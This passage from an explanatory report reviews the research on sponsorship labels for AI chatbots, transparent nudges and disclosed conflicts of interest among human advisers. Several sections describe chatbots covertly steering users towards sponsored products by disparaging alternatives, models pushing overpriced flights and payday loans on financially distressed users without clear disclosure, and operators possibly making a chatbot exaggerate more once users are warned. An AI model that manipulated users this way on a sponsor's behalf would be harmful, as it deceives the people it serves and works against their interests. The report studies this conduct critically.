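The researchers suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice. The wording of the question may also have lowered the figures. The researchers asked about "bias", and someone who had read that certain books were sponsored might not have thought of open promotion as bias.

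Hiding the persuasion reduced the chatbot's sales more than labelling did. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books subtly, 40.7% of people chose one, 14.8 percentage points fewer than when it labelled the books and promoted them openly. The researchers tested these two versions over the same three days, so this comparison is firmer than the one between labels and no labels.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. The researchers then told them which books had been sponsored and let them decide again. In the three persuasive versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop is proportionally larger, because fewer than four in ten had kept the book at first. With the unlabelled persuasive chatbot, 26 of the roughly 152 people who had kept their book (17%) switched to the dollar, and five people switched from the dollar to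 the book.

The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels throughout, which suggests that they learned something from the debriefing that they had not learned from the labels. But participants could not exchange their book for another, so the result does not show how many would have chosen differently. Most of them also preferred a dollar to the book, although books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average. They had little reason to resist persuasion when so little was at stake, and forewarnings also have the least effect when a topic does not affect people personally. People might give a label more attention when choosing a mortgage.

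### Why a label fits a separate advertisement better

A conventional online advertisement sits in its own box, so a label on it covers everything the advertiser paid for. In the e-book experiment, however, the chatbot promoted sponsored books partly through how it described the unsponsored ones. Without labels, it added caveats or discouraging remarks to unsponsored books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave unsponsored books flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. It did nearly the same with labels.

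Both tactics predicted people's choices better than enthusiastic praise did, but this is only an association because the researchers did not vary the tactics at random. A reader who sees "Sponsored" beside one book can discount the praise for it, but the label does not show her that the chatbot has talked down the other four. The labelled chatbot also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

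Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence by comparing two situations:

influence = probability of choosing the product with the sponsor's intervention − probability without it

If a chatbot names a product because someone paid for it, the company running the chatbot can put a label next to the name. But if sponsorship has changed which drawbacks the answer mentions, or which products it leaves out, there may be no particular sentence to label. A user sees only one answer and cannot tell how it would have read without a sponsor. Researchers can estimate the difference by giving some people a neutral chatbot.

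Qiu and Mei also describe advertising that steers users towards particular actions or gradually changes their preferences. If, across many conversations, an assistant encouraged someone to value convenience over price, a label on any one message would reveal little of the influence. A general notice that sponsors may affect answers would cover all these cases, but it would be as vague as other general warnings.

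### How AI assistants mark advertising now

The large AI companies mostly describe their advertisements as separate from the assistant's answers. Qiu and Mei compiled these descriptions from the companies' documentation as of May 2026. OpenAI shows advertisements below ChatGPT's answers to some users on its Free and Go plans. It says it labels them clearly, separates them visually and does not let them influence the answers. Microsoft places advertisements below the answers in its assistant, Copilot, and introduces them with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Google shows advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

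Other companies have different advertising policies. Perplexity lets users buy products through its assistant but says advertisers cannot pay to appear among the suggestions. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertising across its platforms, and its documentation does not describe paid placements in the AI's answers. Anthropic says its assistant, Claude, will not carry advertisements and advertisers will not influence its responses.

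If these descriptions are accurate, advertising in the main assistants is closer to a labelled box than to the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment, so the 61.2% figure is not an estimate of its effect. But users cannot easily check the descriptions. A "Sponsored" label on an advertisement below an answer does not show whether commercial interests also shaped the answer. It also does not show why a user is seeing that particular advertisement, which in ChatGPT may depend on their past conversations.

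### Asking for a comparison table

Users may be able to protect themselves by changing what they ask for. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. A simulated customer wanted to fly to Mumbai and could take a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one with a similar schedule for $500–700. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials.

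The researchers then added a short request to the customer's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0%. With two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, they fell from 53% to zero in 200 trials.

The table may explain only part of the drop, because the request also told the assistant to choose by price. When the researchers asked for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table, the rate still fell to 2.4% for the open-weight models and 6.5% for the OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, with rates of 20.1% and 16.5% respectively.

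No people took part, so the experiment shows how the models' recommendations changed but not how users would have chosen. There is still good reason to think a table would help users, because a customer who sees $600 next to $1,300 can weigh those prices against the assistant's pitch, while a "Sponsored" label gives her no figures to compare.

The method suits flights better than books. Price and departure time are easy to check, but a table of novels would have to describe their plots and style, and a biased assistant could slant those descriptions as easily as it could slant a paragraph. The assistant in the flight test also had only two options. With thousands of products, it would have to decide which to include, and a sponsor could influence that decision.

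Users also will not think to ask for a table unless they suspect a problem, and they cannot count on the assistant to alert them to one. In another test, the customer asked to book the unsponsored airline. The open-weight models' answers included a sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and 72% of those answers did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. The 72% figure is uncertain because the AI models that graded the answers often disagreed about what counted as clear disclosure.

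A table is least likely to help people who cannot shop around. When a simulated user described being in financial distress and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, the open-weight models promoted them in 95.8% of trials and the two OpenAI models did so in every trial.

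## Nudges that work when they are explained

People learn from a "Sponsored" label only that someone paid for the message. Researchers who study nudges have tried fuller notices, which describe what is steering people and why. A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any or changing their price. The usual example is a default, the option people get if they do nothing, such as a pre-ticked box.

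In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens argued that nudges "typically work best in the dark". He suggested that rearranging the food in a school cafeteria to improve students' diets might work less well if the school tells them what it has done and why. According to *Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015), a House of Lords committee thought in 2011 that it was more ethical to tell people directly about a nudge, but was willing to accept nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because fuller transparency might make them less effective. If Bovens was right, notices that protect people from unwanted nudges would also weaken helpful ones.

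### How a default steers choice

Suppose Riverside Buses sells tickets online and preselects a flexible fare that costs £3 more than the standard one. A traveller may keep it to avoid comparing fares, or because she takes it as a recommendation, assuming that the company preselects whatever suits most passengers. The flexible fare may also become her reference point, so that she asks what she would lose by giving it up, not whether she would pay £3 to add it. Losses tend to matter more to people than gains of the same size. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) also draws on a theory that people think first of reasons to keep the default, and that these first reasons influence them most.

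Now suppose a notice beside the fare reads "We preselected this fare because more people buy it that way." Switching fares takes as much effort as before. The notice confirms that the company wants her to buy the flexible fare, but she may have guessed that already. If she trusts the company, she may still treat the preselection as advice. She also still compares the fares starting from the preselected one. Steffel and colleagues liken this to a visual illusion, which doesn't disappear when people know about it. She knows which way the preselection pushes her, but she can't tell how the fares would have looked to her if the company had ticked neither.

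The implied recommendation is probably the easiest of the three mechanisms for a notice to weaken, because a notice can reveal that the company chose the default for its own benefit.

### Medical forms with the answers already ticked

Loewenstein and colleagues tested disclosed defaults on advance directives, forms on which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The volunteers, Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers aged about 50 on average, filled in a hypothetical form online covering five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes. They were randomly given a form with answers already ticked, either to accept treatment to prolong life or to decline it in favour of comfort. Some participants were told about the defaults before they started, and the rest only after they finished.

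Among people who had read nothing beforehand, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when the form had comfort ticked by default, and 30.2% did when it had longer life ticked, a difference of 16.7 percentage points. Among people who knew about the defaults, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a difference of 9.5 points.

The notice removed an estimated 43% of the default's influence, close to the half that an intent disclosure removed in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment. The researchers say only that the notice "may have weakened" the default. They emphasise that the default still worked, and call this good news for policymakers who want to be open about nudges.

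One possible reason for the drop is that the notice told people that other participants had received the opposite ticks, which left little reason to see the ticks as a recommendation. A hospital would be more likely to explain that doctors had chosen the default deliberately, and the researchers suspect that this explanation would have preserved more of the default's effect.

The people who learned about the defaults afterwards then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The first form's default still made a difference of 11 percentage points (47.3% against 36.3%), even though keeping an earlier answer no longer saved any clicks and participants now knew the ticks had been random. The researchers think the original ticks may have changed how people thought about the treatments, although some participants may have wanted to be consistent or not bothered to think again.

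### Climate donations with real money

In a second experiment, participants had their own money at stake. Bruns and four co-authors (2019, *Environmental Policy*) gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and asked how much they would donate to climate protection. The researchers used the donations to buy and cancel European carbon permits. One group typed in an amount. The others saw a button for giving €8 and another for choosing a different amount. Most also saw a sentence of explanation.

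| What students saw | Students | Average gift | Share of the default's influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 85 | €1.82 | – |
| €8 default, no explanation | 171 | €2.95 | – |
| Default, with a notice that it "might have an influence on your decision" | 162 | €3.04 | −8% |
| Default, with a notice that it was "meant to encourage higher contributions" | 39 | €2.92 | 3% |
| Default, with both notices | 41 | €2.85 | 9% |

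None of the notices made a significant difference. Bruns and his co-authors had expected the first notice to provoke reactance, but students who read it did not report more anger or feeling more pushed. Its effect was also not clearly different for students prone to reactance.

The estimates are less precise than they look in the table. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of about −€0.55 to +€0.73 for the first notice's effect on gifts. The default raised gifts by €1.13, so the notice could have removed up to about half of the default's influence. Only about 40 students received each of the other two notices, so their effects are even less certain.

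Only about one student in ten gave exactly €8. The default worked mainly by raising the share of students who gave anything, from 52% to 71%. Students who rejected the €8 button still gave more often, which saved effort cannot easily explain. The €8 may have worked as an anchor, and anchors still influenced warned people in Wilson and colleagues' experiments too.

### A landlord who admits his motives

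Steffel and colleagues asked whether a notice helps more when the person who set the default is acting in his own interest. They had 817 people imagine renting an apartment with up to 14 energy-saving upgrades. The landlord said he wanted tenants to take the upgrades, either to help the environment or to save himself money through a tax break. Some people started with every upgrade included in the rent and could remove any they didn't want for a discount. Others started with none and could pay to add them. The landlord told some people before they chose, and others afterward, how this arrangement would affect their choices.

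People kept 11.2 upgrades on average when the rent included them by default, but added only 5.5 when it did not. Hearing the explanation beforehand did not significantly reduce this difference, even when the landlord wanted the tax break. His selfish motive lowered the average number of upgrades from 8.9 to 7.9, but the drop was similar whether or not the upgrades were the default.

The same thing happened in a related experiment with luxury upgrades that mainly benefited the landlord. Telling tenants that he wanted them to choose the upgrades reduced the average number chosen from 6.1 to 4.9, again with no sign that it weakened the default itself. Tenants who had to add each upgrade cut back about as much as those who had the upgrades included by default, although only the second group had a default in favour of the upgrades to correct for. People resisted what the landlord wanted but did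 not correct for the way he had arranged the choice.

The notices also improved people's opinion of the landlord. Those who read the explanation before choosing rated his conduct as more ethical than those who read it afterwards (4.98 against 4.42 on a 7-point scale) and were more eager to deal with him again (4.71 against 3.95). Disclosure raised trust here but left influence about the same. Some AI labels have also failed to reduce influence, though they lowered trust.

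The default had less influence when people who saw the notice also wrote a short note, before choosing, on why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. The default made a difference of 4.4 upgrades with the notice alone and 2.4 with the notes as well, a reduction of 46%. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing had no such benefit. In a further experiment, people who wrote their notes before choosing gave a more balanced set of reasons than those who wrote them afterwards, so the exercise probably worked by making people consider the alternative.

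### What the pooled studies show

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications, with a total of 15,855 participants. Each tested a nudge with an explanation against the same nudge without one. The paper reports Hedges' g, which is d adjusted slightly for small samples. A positive g for behaviour means that people followed the explained nudge more.

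Explaining a nudge seemed to strengthen its effect on behaviour slightly. The average effect of explaining it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.23. The researchers found no significant effect on other outcomes, including people's intentions, their satisfaction with their choice and their view of whoever had set up the nudge.

An earlier version of the analysis, *'Fear of the Light'?* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2023), found no difference. It pooled 114 comparisons from 19 publications and, after adjusting for results that came from the same study, obtained an average of 0.07, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.18. That version combined choices with opinions and feelings, whereas the later one analysed them separately and added newer studies. The change from "no difference" to "slightly stronger" is therefore partly due to how the researchers grouped the results.

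Several findings cast doubt on the positive figure. Small studies tended to report larger benefits, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. Two methods of correcting for this gave estimates just below zero (−0.09 and −0.04), while a third raised the estimate to 0.40. The average was only 0.04 in studies with plans registered in advance. Explained and unexplained nudges did not differ significantly in the studies that included a group with no nudge.

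The pooled evidence counts against the large loss of effect that Bovens predicted, but a modest loss is still possible. The interval for one of the corrected estimates extends down to −0.13. A loss of that size would remove a third of the default's total effect in the climate experiment, which was about 0.39.

The evidence also covers a narrow range of situations. Of the 117 comparisons, 103 (88%) involved defaults and 102 took place online. Only two were field tests, both on food choices, and their average effect was close to zero (0.02). The result may not apply to nudges that work in other ways, such as telling people what their neighbours do.

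### Did participants understand the notice, and did they mind?

*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024), another review, also concludes that disclosed nudges almost always keep their effect, but it questions whether the experiments have really tested awareness, because researchers seldom confirm that participants understood the notice. When researchers did check, often only about half of participants, or fewer, answered simple multiple-choice questions correctly.

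People who get no notice may still spot the nudge. In two experiments that Michaelsen cites, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option unaided, and almost 60% did when a notice pointed it out. Comparing the two groups can therefore understate the effect of awareness. As a rough example, suppose noticing a default halves its effect on a person. The default would then keep 83% of its full strength in the group without a notice and 70% in the group with one. Researchers would measure a reduction of only 16%, although the effect had fallen by half among those who noticed. However, Michaelsen also mentions a few studies in which participants who were aware of the nudge behaved much like the rest.

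A notice can also be a nudge itself. Many of the experiments asked online workers to answer extra questions for little or no pay, and one notice said that complying would guarantee that the researchers could "accomplish our research objectives". These workers depend on researchers to approve their work, so some may have read the notice as a request. When Yavor Paunov and colleagues tested one of their notices without the default, the notice changed behaviour at least as much as the default did. Bruns and Fillon's team suspect that such requests inflated their average.

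Finally, participants may have had little reason to resist. Most of the choices were hypothetical or had low stakes, and many of the nudges promoted causes people already approved of, such as charity or healthy food. Michaelsen expects the effect of a notice to depend heavily on whether the nudge fits a person's own values and interests, but few studies have tested this.

### Two readings of the same result

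If a nudge helps people do what they already want, it is good that the nudge still works when it is disclosed. An employer who enrols staff in a pension by default can explain this openly and expect most of them to stay enrolled. But if the influence is unwelcome, the same result means that disclosure fails to protect people. Riverside Buses could explain its preselected fare, sell nearly as many flexible tickets and perhaps earn some goodwill for its honesty. Based on their experiments, Steffel and colleagues tell policymakers that openness need not make defaults less effective, but warn that disclosure alone does not protect consumers.

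The second conclusion has weaker support, because few experiments have used goals that people reject, and the results so far are mixed. The landlord's default still worked after he admitted that he wanted a tax break, but the tenants only imagined the choice, so they lost nothing by it. In a lottery experiment that Michaelsen describes, disclosure weakened the effect of a message that nudged people towards a high-risk option. Chew (2023) presented a study of 343 people in which learning of a medical default that conflicted with their preferences made them more interested in recording their own wishes, apparently because of reactance. But the comparison group had no default, so the study cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of the default itself.

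People with firm preferences may also not need to be told about a default. In the advance-directive study, more than 75% of every group chose comfort as their overall goal, whichever answer was already ticked on the form. Defaults may therefore be most worrying when people hold a preference loosely or haven't yet worked out what they prefer.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI. An assistant that fills in a form or puts one product at the top of a list uses something close to a default, whereas a chatbot that argues for a policy makes claims that people can dispute.

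To test how a notice affects people who reject a nudge's goal, researchers would first have to record what each participant wants. They would then assign those who reject the goal to no default, a hidden default or an explained one. The choice should require participants to give up something real. Someone other than the researcher should set the default, so that nobody complies as a favour to the researcher, and everyone should answer the same questions about what they noticed. The experiment would also have to be large. If the default were as strong as the one in the climate study, each group would need somewhat more than 400 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a notice halved the default's effect.

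## Disclosed conflicts of interest and what they do to advisers and clients

Human advisers are less predictable than a preselected fare, because they can change their advice once they know that clients will read a disclosure. The fare steers buyers in much the same way with or without a notice explaining it. Researchers have studied advisers' responses mainly in conflicts of interest, where a personal stake conflicts with the duty to give good advice, as when a doctor earns a fee for each patient she sends to a drug trial. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), notes that virtually all policies on such conflicts include disclosure, and many include nothing else.

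### The coin-jar experiment

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure protects clients. They randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or clients, then had the clients estimate the value of six jars of coins, one per round. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full results.

The advisers first examined the jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The experimenter shuffled these suggestions and gave one to each client. The clients then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and wrote their own estimates.

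Clients earned up to $5 for an accurate estimate and nothing if they were more than $5 off. One group of advisers also earned more when the client was accurate, and their clients knew this. The other advisers had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the client overestimated, up to $5.50. Half of their clients were not told about the conflict. The rest read a note about it in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion.

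| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more when clients knew about the conflict. Their suggestions were $4 higher than those of advisers whose conflict was hidden, but the two groups' private estimates were almost the same. Advisers were also paid for the accuracy of these private estimates.

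The typical size of a client's error, whether too high or too low, was $1.55 larger with disclosure than without it. The clients' average estimate of $18.14 was still close to the jars' average of $18.16, because high and low estimates cancelled out. Clients also earned 21% less with disclosure, a difference just short of statistical significance.

The researchers announced each jar's true value in the last three rounds, but clients earned no more in those rounds than in the first three. Three rounds of feedback may have been too few for clients to learn how far to discount the advice.

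### When disclosure backfires

The effect on clients depends on how both sides respond. Let the discount be the whole gap between an adviser's suggestion and the client's final estimate, whether she subtracts an amount or simply gives the advice less weight. Then:

change in client's estimate = added exaggeration − added discount

In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure raised advisers' average suggestion by $4.00, from $20.16 to $24.16. Clients discounted the advice more, by $6.02 instead of $3.35, but this extra $2.67 did not offset the increase. Their average estimate rose by $1.33, from $16.81 to $18.14. If advisers already push estimates too high, disclosure makes the estimates worse whenever it adds more to the exaggeration than to the discount.

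Clients whose advisers shared their interests estimated $14.21. The hidden conflict raised estimates above that by $2.60 and the disclosed one by $3.93, so the share of influence removed was −51%, meaning that influence was greater with disclosure. The $1.33 difference between the two conflict groups was not statistically significant, so the evidence of harm comes from the larger errors.

Coins were also an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so an exaggerated suggestion could accidentally bring a client closer to the truth. Cain describes a second experiment that instead had 261 people advise on or estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers had extra information about recent sales and tax valuations, and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Each client kept the same adviser for all four houses.

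The houses had sold for $190,384 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,138, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394. Clients discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, but still not enough.

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports a clearer case of disclosure backfiring. Clients guessed how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in. They could see only nine of the dots, while advisers knew that 409 were filled in. Advisers earned $5 if the client guessed too high and $10 if the guess was at least 100 too high.

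| Effect of disclosing the conflict | Coin jars | House prices | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added exaggeration | $4.00 | $19,256 | 62.7 |
| Added discount | $2.67 | $10,860 | −23.6 |
| Change in client's estimate | +$1.33 | +$8,396 | +86.3 |
| Change in client's pay per estimate | −$0.34 | −$0.50 | −$0.72 |

The change in estimates was statistically significant only in the dot experiment, and the change in pay only in the house experiment. In the dot experiment, clients discounted the suggestions less. They reported less trust in advisers who disclosed a conflict, yet their average estimate was even higher than the average suggestion. They had seen only 1% of the grid, so they had little information of their own.

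A later replication of the house-price experiment again found that advisers exaggerated more after disclosure, but found little or no effect on clients' estimates. When the researcher combined the two experiments, clients earned less with disclosure. The change in advisers' behaviour is therefore better established than the change in clients' estimates.

Clients may discount advice too little partly because knowing an adviser's motive does not tell them how much the adviser exaggerated. Cain and Don Moore had 112 students estimate quantities such as the US population after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, and others that it came from someone trying to push it down. Neither warning significantly reduced the figure's influence. The figures came without arguments, which may explain why the warnings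 had less effect than the disclosure of intent that halved a chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### Why advisers exaggerate more

Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest might exaggerate more for two reasons. They may expect clients to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate (strategic exaggeration), or they may feel entitled to give more biased advice because they have warned the client (moral licensing). An adviser who feels licensed may exaggerate even if she expects the client to ignore the warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both mechanisms in follow-up studies and concluded that each can make advice more biased.

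The first experiment by Sah and colleagues helps to separate strategy from a lighter conscience as explanations. Conflicted advisers earned a prize draw if they persuaded a client to choose the worse of two draws. Successful advisers then privately chose a draw for themselves. Of those who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better draw, compared with only 33% of those who had not. Non-disclosers who took the worse draw acted as if to convince themselves that their advice had been honest. A lighter conscience can explain the difference, but strategy cannot, because the client could no longer react to the adviser's choice. The difference was smaller in a second experiment (65% against 44%) and not statistically significant.

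The 2011 studies also found that showing clients biased and unbiased advice side by side remedied their tendency to discount biased advice too little. The unbiased figure lets clients gauge the size of the bias, which an ordinary disclosure does not. This remedy requires finding an adviser without a conflict and showing both advisers' figures together.

### Why clients follow advice they distrust

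Disclosure can also put pressure on clients to do what the adviser wants. Sah and colleagues showed this in six experiments with pairs of strangers. In each pair, the adviser recommended one of two lotteries, A or B, to the client, and the roll of a die decided the prize. Lottery A had clearly better prizes, and in a pre-test 98% of people preferred it. Conflicted advisers got a prize draw of their own only if the client chose B. In five of the experiments, clients could see all the prizes, so they could tell without advice that A was better.

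In the first experiment, 42% of clients with conflicted advisers chose B when the adviser said nothing about the conflict, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. Among clients whose adviser recommended B, disclosure lowered trust in the advice from 3.35 to 2.86 on a 5-point scale and raised discomfort about refusing it from 2.57 to 3.14. The researchers compare this to meeting a beggar. Once both people know that the client's choice will help the adviser, the disclosure works like a request for a favour.

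| How clients chose | Chose the worse lottery, no disclosure | Chose it after the adviser's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the adviser, small prizes | 42% | 76% |
| In front of the adviser, larger prizes | 30% | 75% |
| In front of the adviser, who alone knew one of the prizes | 55% | 82% |
| In front of the adviser, before a chance to change | 21% | 71% |
| The same clients after reconsidering in private | 21% | 41% |
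| In private from the start | 12% | 42% |

Privacy reduced the pressure but did not remove it. Clients who chose in private from the start were still much more likely to pick the worse lottery after a disclosure. They may have worried about the adviser's reaction, because the adviser would learn the outcome days later from whether a voucher arrived.

Who disclosed the conflict also mattered. In the fourth experiment, 77% of clients chose the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict. When the researchers disclosed it in a written notice instead, 60% chose that lottery if the notice said the adviser knew the client had read it, and 43% if it said the adviser did not know. Trust was about the same in all three groups. All the clients had the same information about the adviser's stake, so a wish to help the adviser cannot by itself explain the difference.

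A client may also worry that refusing advice will look like an accusation, a fear researchers call "insinuation anxiety". If a doctor mentions her fee for referring patients to a drug trial, a patient who then refuses to join may seem to be calling her corrupt. Cain and Banker (2020) list this fear among the harmful side effects of disclosure in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* It differs from the pressure to do a favour, because a patient may feel no duty to raise his doctor's income but still not want to insult her.

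When 112 people imagined being that patient and heard a recording of the doctor, mentioning the fee raised this worry from 2.41 to 3.13 on a 5-point scale. The disclosure did not significantly change how likely they said they were to follow the advice, perhaps because they also trusted the doctor less.

A face-to-face experiment on a ferry had a different result. Passengers could take $5 for completing a survey or enter a lottery worth slightly less on average. When nobody recommended the lottery, 8% chose it, and 20% did when the male interviewer recommended it. When he also said that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did. Nearly all of the increase after this disclosure came from women, whose rate rose from 15% to 47%, while the rate for men barely changed. The researchers could not tell whether women and men responded differently because of perceived authority, different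 expectations about cooperation or something else. Reported insinuation anxiety rose only slightly, so it may not account for the whole effect.

### When reputation or punishment keeps advisers honest

Advisers in the coin-jar experiment had little to lose by exaggerating. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that the conflict of interest was the only pressure on them, and that dishonesty should be common when people risk little by it. Advisers who want repeat business may behave differently.

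Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the coin-jar finding that disclosure can make advice more biased. But the effect shrank, and could even reverse, as participants gained experience and advisers could build reputations. According to Cain and Banker, Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when clients could punish bad advice.

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosing a conflict could make advice less biased when the professional norm was to put clients first, and more biased when advisers expected people to look after themselves. Disclosure seems to remind advisers of what their profession expects.

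Cain and Banker argue that these favourable results depend on conditions that seldom exist outside a laboratory. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range for the true value, so feedback often exposed advice outside that range as a lie. Church and Kuang's experiment automatically penalised bad advisers if the client sought a penalty. A real patient can rarely prove that a doctor's recommendation was dishonest, and the doctor may sincerely believe in it. Cain and Banker also say that some of Sah's experiments let financial advisers, but not medical ones, plausibly deny giving bad advice. They argue that when Sah removed this difference, the results showed only that disclosure reduces deliberate lying in experiments that invoke medical norms.

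Cain co-wrote the coin-jar paper, so he is defending his own work, but the house-price experiment gives his argument some support. Clients kept the same adviser for four rounds and, before the last two, learned the true prices of earlier houses, yet disclosure still reduced their pay. Four rounds may be too few to build a reputation. Together, the experiments suggest that repeated contact helps most when clients can tell biased advice from an honest mistake and respond to it.

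### Advisers who can turn the conflict down

Many professionals can avoid a conflict, as a doctor does by refusing gifts from a drug company. Sah and Loewenstein repeated their dot experiment but let advisers choose between payment for the client's accuracy and a larger payment for a large overestimate. The conflict was accepted by 63% of advisers who could keep their choice hidden and 33% of those who had to disclose it.

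Clients benefited because fewer advisers had a reason to mislead them. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who came within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who accepted the conflict despite having to disclose it did not exaggerate significantly more than those who accepted it in secret, perhaps because people feel less entitled to exploit a conflict they chose.

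A third experiment, with 248 pairs, gave similar results. Advisers accepted the conflict 39% of the time when it stayed hidden and 16% when they had to disclose it. When disclosure was voluntary, just under a quarter accepted the conflict, and every adviser who refused it told the client. Clients knew when an adviser had chosen to disclose nothing, which probably made silence look suspicious. People are less likely to notice a missing disclosure in everyday life.

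Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, their spending there, including gifts to doctors, fell between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein say that disclosure appears to have discouraged financial ties, but they cannot tell whether doctors or companies made the change. The trend alone does not prove that disclosure caused the fall. Sah and colleagues cite research suggesting that disclosure laws are unlikely to have a large effect on doctors' prescribing.

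Even expert readers may make little use of a disclosure. *Conflict of Interest Disclosures Don't Alter the Recommendations of Peer Reviewers* (Maderer, 2019) describes a study of scientists who review papers for journals. Disclosures did not change their evaluations, even when a paper's authors had reported a conflict. They also did not change ratings of aspects such as the paper's methods, conclusions and objectivity. The reviewers could examine the research itself, so ignoring the disclosure was not necessarily a mistake.

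A disclosure can also increase trust by suggesting expertise, especially when readers do not stop to think about what it means. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found this in a field study and five experiments on short, conspicuous blog disclosures, reported in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*. When a disclosure instead causes distrust, people may reject good advice. A patient who turns down a necessary operation because the surgeon earns a fee for it may be worse off than if he had never learned of the fee. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, say this research has overlooked how disclosure affects an adviser's relationship with clients when the advice is good.

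### What carries over to an AI adviser

These experiments used human advisers, so applying their results to AI is mostly inference. A chatbot's advice can become more biased after disclosure even if the chatbot feels no guilt or licence, because its operator, the company that deploys it and writes its instructions, can make the advice more biased.

Suppose Riverside Buses has to put a sponsor notice on its bus-lane chatbot and finds that residents then discount the chatbot's claim that the lane saves ten minutes. The company could instruct the chatbot to claim fourteen instead. In the earlier example, the resident estimated 6.5 minutes when she made no correction for bias, which was 3.5 below the chatbot's claim. If the chatbot claimed fourteen, she would have to go 7.5 minutes below the claim to reach the same estimate.

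The operator's staff might make this change because they feel, as human advisers seem to, that users have had fair warning. It could also happen without anyone deciding to exaggerate. A company that tests many versions of its chatbot and keeps the one that sells most may end up with the version that best counteracts the notice.

This possibility affects how to read the AI experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept information about the notice off the server running their chatbot, and in the e-book experiment the researchers wrote the chatbots' instructions themselves. These designs isolate how users respond to a disclosure, but they cannot show how a profit-seeking operator would respond. An intent disclosure that halves a chatbot's influence today could achieve less once operators adjust to it. Researchers could test this by paying people to write instructions for a persuasive chatbot and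 telling a random half that users will see a disclosure. They could then compare the two groups' instructions and the users' final choices.

Social pressure is probably weaker with an AI. People often use chatbots in private, and the platform can disclose the conflict instead of the chatbot. Privacy and disclosure by someone other than the adviser both reduced compliance with human advisers. Users may also care little about hurting a chatbot's feelings. But the pressure could return if the chatbot says a purchase will help a struggling family business, or if a human salesperson sits beside the customer and reads out an AI's recommendation.

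Side-by-side advice could be easier to provide with AI, because a user can ask a second assistant the same question in seconds. It would work as a remedy only if the second assistant had no stake in the answer and did not repeat the first one's errors.

Punishment could also work better against a chatbot's operator than against a doctor. A doctor's bias may be unconscious, and each patient usually sees only one recommendation. A chatbot's instructions are written down, and an investigator can ask the chatbot the same question thousands of times, with and without the sponsor's instructions. This weakens Cain and Banker's objection that clients can rarely prove bias, provided regulators can obtain the instructions. That comparison helps less if the bias comes from the model's training, because there may be no instruction to find.

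Disclosure might also lead AI companies to refuse sponsorship so that they can tell users they are independent, as the advisers in the dot experiments did. Anthropic's promise to keep advertisers out of Claude's answers is consistent with this, but it does not show that a disclosure rule would lead other companies to do the same. A company that depends on advertising would give up far more money than the few dollars at stake in the experiments.

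## Telling people that the source is an AI

Many laws and bills on AI disclosure require only a label telling people that the source is an AI, which doesn't reveal any conflict of interest. The label could still reduce the AI's influence if people give a machine's arguments less weight than a person's.

### Policy messages with different bylines

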